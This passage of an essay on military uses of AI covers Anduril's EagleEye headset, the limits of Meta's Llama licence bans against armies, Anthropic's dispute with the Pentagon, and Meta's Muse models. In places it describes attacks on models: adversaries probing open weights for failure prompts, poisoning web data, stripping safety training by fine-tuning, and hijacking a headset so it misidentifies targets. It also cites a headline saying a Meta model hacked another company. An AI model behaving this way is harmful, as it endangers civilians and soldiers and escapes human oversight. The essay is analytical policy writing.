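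Anduril has already decided to change the night-time design. In phase one, the sensor bar folds down over the glasses after dark. Barnett called this a good way to check the rest of the system but the wrong solution for night use. Phase two puts high-resolution digital displays closer to the eye, with a field of view about 70 percent wider than that of current night-vision systems. Standard goggles show roughly 40 degrees, so the new displays would show nearly 70 degrees, about the same as the early IVAS headsets.

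Luckey's promise about nausea will be harder to keep with the new design. He blames nausea on a mismatch between what the eyes see and what the inner ear senses, often because the image lags behind head movements. Daytime glasses largely avoid this because the soldier looks through them directly. With digital night vision, the soldier sees the world only as a camera image on a screen, so any delay affects the whole view.

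Barnett said that phase two would bring "several hundred" systems, but the company later put the number of prototypes at 170 and said the total would reach the hundreds once it adds early production units for testing. Tests should begin in late January or early February 2027. Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2, Eyes Potential Army Downselect* gives a similar timetable. The Army could choose a winner and award a production contract in fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes by October 2026, according to Marra.

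Almost everything public about the Ranger tests comes from Anduril. In August, the company was still waiting for the Army's permission to quote the Rangers' feedback. That feedback matters more than any specification, because soldiers' complaints were a major reason IVAS failed.

### Mental load and mistaken targets

Anduril claims that EagleEye "reduces weight and cognitive load". The display glasses are light, at about 110 grams, but that excludes the other equipment. The company also has a reasonable case that its controls are simpler. Barnett said that some functions that once took 21 button presses now take two, and that soldiers can quickly clear the display to return to their natural view. A squad leader who now uses a radio, a map and several apps might well welcome having everything in one place.

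Jonathan Wong of RAND, a policy research organisation, doubts that the headset will lighten the load on soldiers. His scepticism seems right, at least until someone measures the load. Fewer button presses make each task easier, but the headset also gives soldiers more tasks. A rifleman who flies a drone without a dedicated pilot takes on some of the pilot's work while also trying to stay alive. Voice commands would reduce that work, but the rifleman would still have to watch what the drone finds. The Congressional Research Service lists "cognitive overload" among the possible drawbacks of IVAS, and the same worry applies to its successor.

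The Army could settle much of this by giving squads the same mission with and without the headset, then counting missed threats and wrong identifications and measuring how long each decision took. It would also be useful to ask soldiers whether they like the glasses, but soldiers can like a display even if it distracts them.

The most serious risk is mistakes about targets. The Congressional Research Service warns that an enemy who gained control of IVAS could make it misidentify people and vehicles, leading troops to kill civilians or their own side. Even without a hack, image-recognition software may mistake a farmer's tool for a rifle, or a teammate's position may be out of date. A soldier with seconds to decide will find it hard to ignore a hostile marker that appears over a real person.

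Approval by the chain of command helps only if the commander can catch the error. A commander who sees the drone's original video might notice that the "rifle" is a shovel, but one who sees only the same marker on a Lattice map has no independent information and is approving the software's judgement along with the soldier's request. Human approval is still much better than none, but the protection it gives will depend on what the commander sees and how long he has to look at it.

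### Meta's hold on the headset

Meta should have more control over the headset than over Llama, which users can download, because Anduril needs Meta to keep delivering parts such as waveguides. Meta could therefore write conditions into the supply contract, such as which countries may buy the headset or whether it may control weapons, and stop shipments if Anduril broke them. The companies announced no such terms, and Meta may not have wanted any.

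This leverage has limits. Meta cannot easily take back glasses the Army already owns, and Luckey hopes that dozens of companies will make headsets compatible with EagleEye within ten years. But a hardware supplier that withdraws can at least cause an expensive delay. By contrast, if Meta objected to how Anduril used Llama, Anduril would still have its copy of the weights, and it could switch to Gemini or Claude without changing the glasses.

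## Can a company control how armies use a model it has given away?

A company mostly can't control how armies use a model once the weights are public. It can ban military use in the licence, but to enforce the ban it has to discover the violation, bring the user before a court with jurisdiction, and win an order that still does some good after the user has copied the model. Meta would probably fail at all three against a foreign army. It would have a better chance against an American contractor, but it chose to allow such contractors to use Llama for military work.

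### What enforcement takes

Meta cannot see how people use a downloaded copy of Llama, as its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* confirms, so it depends on people who report violations and on users who publicise what they did. The Llama 4 policy gives an email address for such reports. If an army rents Llama from a cloud company, that company may notice a violation, but it would then be enforcing the rules instead of Meta, often under its own terms.

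Other developers disclosed little more about enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) compared ten developers and found that all of them published their lists of prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

Users ignore even the licence terms that anyone can check. Meta requires products built on Llama to display the words "Built with Llama", but almost nobody complies with labelling terms of this kind, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). An intelligence tool on a military network is far harder to spot than a missing label on a public website.

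If Meta does find out about a violation, it could sue for breach of contract, but only if the user accepted the licence, and somebody who got a leaked copy may never have done so. It could also sue for copyright infringement. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 case about model-railway software, a US appeals court ruled that an open-source developer can enforce licence conditions this way. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects Llama's weights at all, because they are produced by an automatic calculation rather than written by people, as that software was.

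The Llama licences let Meta end the agreement after a breach, and the user must then delete the model. This threatens a company selling a product, which could lose customers and money. It matters little to an army, because no outsider can check whether every copy, including the fine-tuned ones, has been deleted from a closed network. Meta would also have difficulty claiming damages, since it gave the model away.

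### A Chinese institute and an American contractor

Meta found out about ChatBIT because its developers, two of them from AMS, published a paper. To enforce its license, Meta would then have had to sue part of a foreign army. US law generally shields foreign governments from lawsuits, and a military intelligence tool may not fall under the exception for commercial activity. A lawsuit in a Chinese court would probably fail too.

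Trade law gives Meta little control either. The *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to obey trade-compliance rules, but US export controls generally do not cover technology that its owner has published for everyone. Meta objected publicly, but AMS researchers still named Llama in their next patent application.

Meta could much more easily pursue an American contractor, which has a known address, a legal department and a reason to stay on good terms with Meta. If the contractor went beyond what Meta had permitted, Meta could sue, but it probably couldn't stop the work. When a contractor infringes a copyright for the government and with its consent, federal law requires the owner to sue the government in a special court, which can award money but cannot order anyone to stop. A contract claim against the company itself might be more effective.

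When Meta granted the exception, it could have asked for more control by reserving the right to audit users, as software suppliers routinely do, limiting its permission to certain tasks, or requiring a yearly report. It did none of these, so its lack of control over American military use is partly a choice, unlike its lack of control over the PLA's use.

### A model with no ban

Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, allows use for any purpose, so an army can plan air strikes with an Apache-licensed model without breaching the licence. The licence sets some conditions on passing copies to others, such as including the licence text and marking changed files, but these don't apply to an army that keeps the model to itself.

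The permission is also irrevocable. If Meta released a model under Apache 2.0 and later learned that a government was using it to pick targets in a war Meta opposed, the company could put its next model under a different licence, but it could not stop the government from using the first one.

### A closed model, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A company has the most control over a closed model that runs on its own servers. Every prompt passes through its computers, so it can keep records, refuse requests and close accounts. It has less control over what people do with the answers. Chinese researchers, for example, trained defense systems on answers from closed models.

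Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 showed how effective this control is when the customer is the company's own government. Anthropic supplied its model Claude for classified work but refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said that they had no interest in either use, that the law already constrained them, and that a supplier should not dictate military operations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with what AI can piece together from data the government may legally buy.

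Neither side gave way. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

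So Anthropic was able to refuse, which Meta can't do with a model the Pentagon already has. But refusing was expensive, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Anthropic also had less technical control than the word "closed" suggests. It told the California court that it could not switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's classified systems. On those systems it relied on a contract, much as Meta relies on a licence. Anthropic still had two advantages over Meta. The Pentagon had no right to retrain Claude to drop its refusals, as Scale AI had done with Llama 3, and it needed Anthropic for each new version.

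### The case for an American standard

Nick Clegg, arguing for opening Llama to the military, predicted that the world would settle on an open standard for AI, as it had with Linux and Android, "whether the United States engages or not". He thought it was therefore better for everyone if the standard was American, an argument that does not rely on controlling users.

Clegg was right that open models would spread, but the strongest ones soon came from China. Lambert noted in October 2026 that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one if two American companies, Meta and Reflection, had not just announced new models. But he also says that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of similar size and quality, even when the Chinese models come out first. This gives Clegg some support, since it suggests that an American company can still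 win users back by releasing a good model.

The comparison with Linux is weaker. Thousands of programs depend on how Linux works, so it is hard to replace. Language models take in and produce ordinary text, and the same free software can run Llama, Qwen or DeepSeek. Anduril was testing three companies' models for its headset at once. Because users can switch models so quickly, making Llama a standard gives the United States much less influence than Clegg hoped.

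It is also unclear how much security the United States would gain if other countries' armies adopted Llama. The United States could not see how they used the model or take it away from them. One benefit would be some assurance that allies were not relying on a Chinese model with hidden flaws. American companies would also gain business.

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter dated 24 July 2026, makes a similar argument and points out that open-source software already underlies systems used by the US military. But an army's engineers can read the source code of such software to find out what it does, which nobody can do with a model's 70 billion weights. If the weights are published, the engineers can test the model as much as they like, but they may still miss a behaviour that only an unusual prompt triggers.

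### "Paper tigers"

Cheung drew the opposite lesson from Llama. He called licence bans "paper tigers" and asked for stronger oversight. He is right about the bans, at least for the PLA.

Before November 2024, Llama's ban on military use probably restrained America's allies more than its rivals. A lawyer at a German or American defense company would read the licence and tell the engineers to choose another model, while a PLA institute could keep using Llama. This is a good argument for the exception, and a better one than Clegg's about global standards.

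Cheung does not say what the oversight should consist of. Once a company has published a model's weights, an overseer has as much trouble as Meta in seeing how people use them, so oversight would have to come before release, by keeping some models closed or giving them only to approved users. Such a rule would have kept later Llamas from Chinese researchers, but it would have left everyone else who used them considerably worse off, and the PLA would have turned to Qwen and DeepSeek a little sooner. The case for the rule is stronger when an American model is clearly ahead of anything China has published. Llama probably was in 2023, but American open models were behind Chinese ones in 2026.

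### Objections to the exception

Other critics think Meta should not have helped any military. Zena Assaad of the Australian National University argued in *The Conversation* in November 2024 that the exception posed a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama, because they might be contributing to military programmes without choosing to.

This worry is mostly misplaced for a developer who runs Llama on his own computer, because Meta sees nothing he types. The Army gains nothing from his use unless he publishes an improvement. The objection is stronger for people who use Meta's apps. Meta trained Llama 4 partly on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on conversations with its AI assistant, and few of those people can have expected their posts and conversations to help an army. Meta's general defense is that American security benefits everyone in democratic countries, but even if that is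 right, it doesn't mean Meta asked for their consent.

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker object to military use of commercial AI models on security grounds. They argue that the policy debate has focused on whether AI could help somebody make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and has neglected what armies already use it for, such as surveillance and choosing targets. Commercial models learn from huge amounts of web text, including personal information that could help an adversary find and track people. An enemy can also plant misleading text online in the hope that a future model will learn from it. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems entirely separate from commercial models.

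Open weights let an enemy run the same Llama model as the US Army and try millions of prompts in private until it finds one that makes the model fail. Clegg would reply that openness also helps defenders, since he credits open-source systems with helping to "identify security vulnerabilities". Both points are true, but defenders have the harder task because they must find and fix most of the weaknesses, while an attacker needs only one.

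The rest of the objection applies equally to Claude, Gemini and GPT, which were also trained on web data. An army that accepted the objection would have to train its own model on vetted data, which would be very expensive and probably give worse results. That seems excessive for a tool that searches aircraft repair manuals, since a technician will usually notice a wrong answer. But the objection is serious when a model is used to choose targets, because the people harmed by an error cannot correct it.

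### What governments have done

Clegg left the ethics to governments. He pointed to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. More than fifty countries have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing governments agreed, among other things, to review new military AI for legality, test it properly, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These commitments are sensible, but they do not legally bind the governments and they place no duty on Meta, Scale AI or Anduril.

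The US government has repeatedly decided not to restrict open weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify limits and recommended that the government watch for risks instead. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule", which would have required companies to get a licence to export the most powerful closed models' weights to many countries, but not to publish weights online. The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal in May 2025, before companies had to comply. Its AI Action Plan of that July encouraged open-weight models, partly for their geopolitical value, but left the decision to publish to developers.

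By August 2026 the debate had shifted to Chinese models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that he did not believe restricting access to foreign open models was "an effective solution", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*. He wanted Washington to remove hurdles for American developers, including those involving training data.

The European Union's AI Act regulates some open models. It relaxes several duties for open-source developers, but this exemption does not cover frontier models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Act has little bearing on armies because it does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

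### Meta's Muse models

Meta has changed its approach several times since Llama 4. In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models (*Introducing Muse Spark*). Meta kept the weights private, and *Life After Llama* described the launch as a pivot away from the open-weights strategy.

On 10 August Meta released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). In a letter published the same day, Zuckerberg named the concentration of AI in a few hands as the biggest risk (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). According to Chan and Ortutay's headline, one of Meta's models had hacked another company days before. The letter also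 set out a new independent board for model releases. Release is the right moment for such a check, since Meta cannot recall a model afterwards.

Glimmer appears to carry no military ban. Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card* (2026) lists the licence simply as Apache 2.0. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison welcomed a "clean Apache 2.0 license" after "the janky Llama licenses of old". The hosting company Baseten mentions a "usage policy" in its profile of Meta AI, but this is a vendor's summary and probably loosely worded.

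The PLA could therefore use Glimmer with Meta's permission, and the model would suit some of its needs. Cheung found that PLA experts were prioritizing small models that can run near the front line. Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Willison ran an 18-gigabyte version on his own computer. But Glimmer would give the PLA little that it didn't already have. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists higher scores for Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3.6-27B at operating a computer (75.6 against 65.9) and working from a command line (60.7 against 51.7), though Glimmer wins on several other tests.

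In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the release of an 816-billion-parameter model that runs on two desktop Macs. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the larger model Meta had promised. This time Meta used a new Muse Model License instead of Apache 2.0. Lambert writes that the new licence brings back an acceptable use policy, along with a "Built with Muse" label and a separate agreement for companies earning more than $20 million a month. He does not say whether the policy bans military use, and Meta's announcement does not mention the subject. He expects many users to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

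Meta also gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training to make misuse harder. This will stop casual misuse, but an army with the weights and some skill can remove much of the safety training by training the model further. The PLA also has little reason to use the model, which Lambert considers weaker than two Chinese open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3.

Meta does not appear to have explained why it dropped the military ban for Glimmer. The most likely reason is that it wanted to win back users, rather than anything to do with armies. Developers disliked the Llama licences, and Alibaba had long offered Qwen models of this size under Apache 2.0. Meta could not have used a standard open-source licence and kept the ban.
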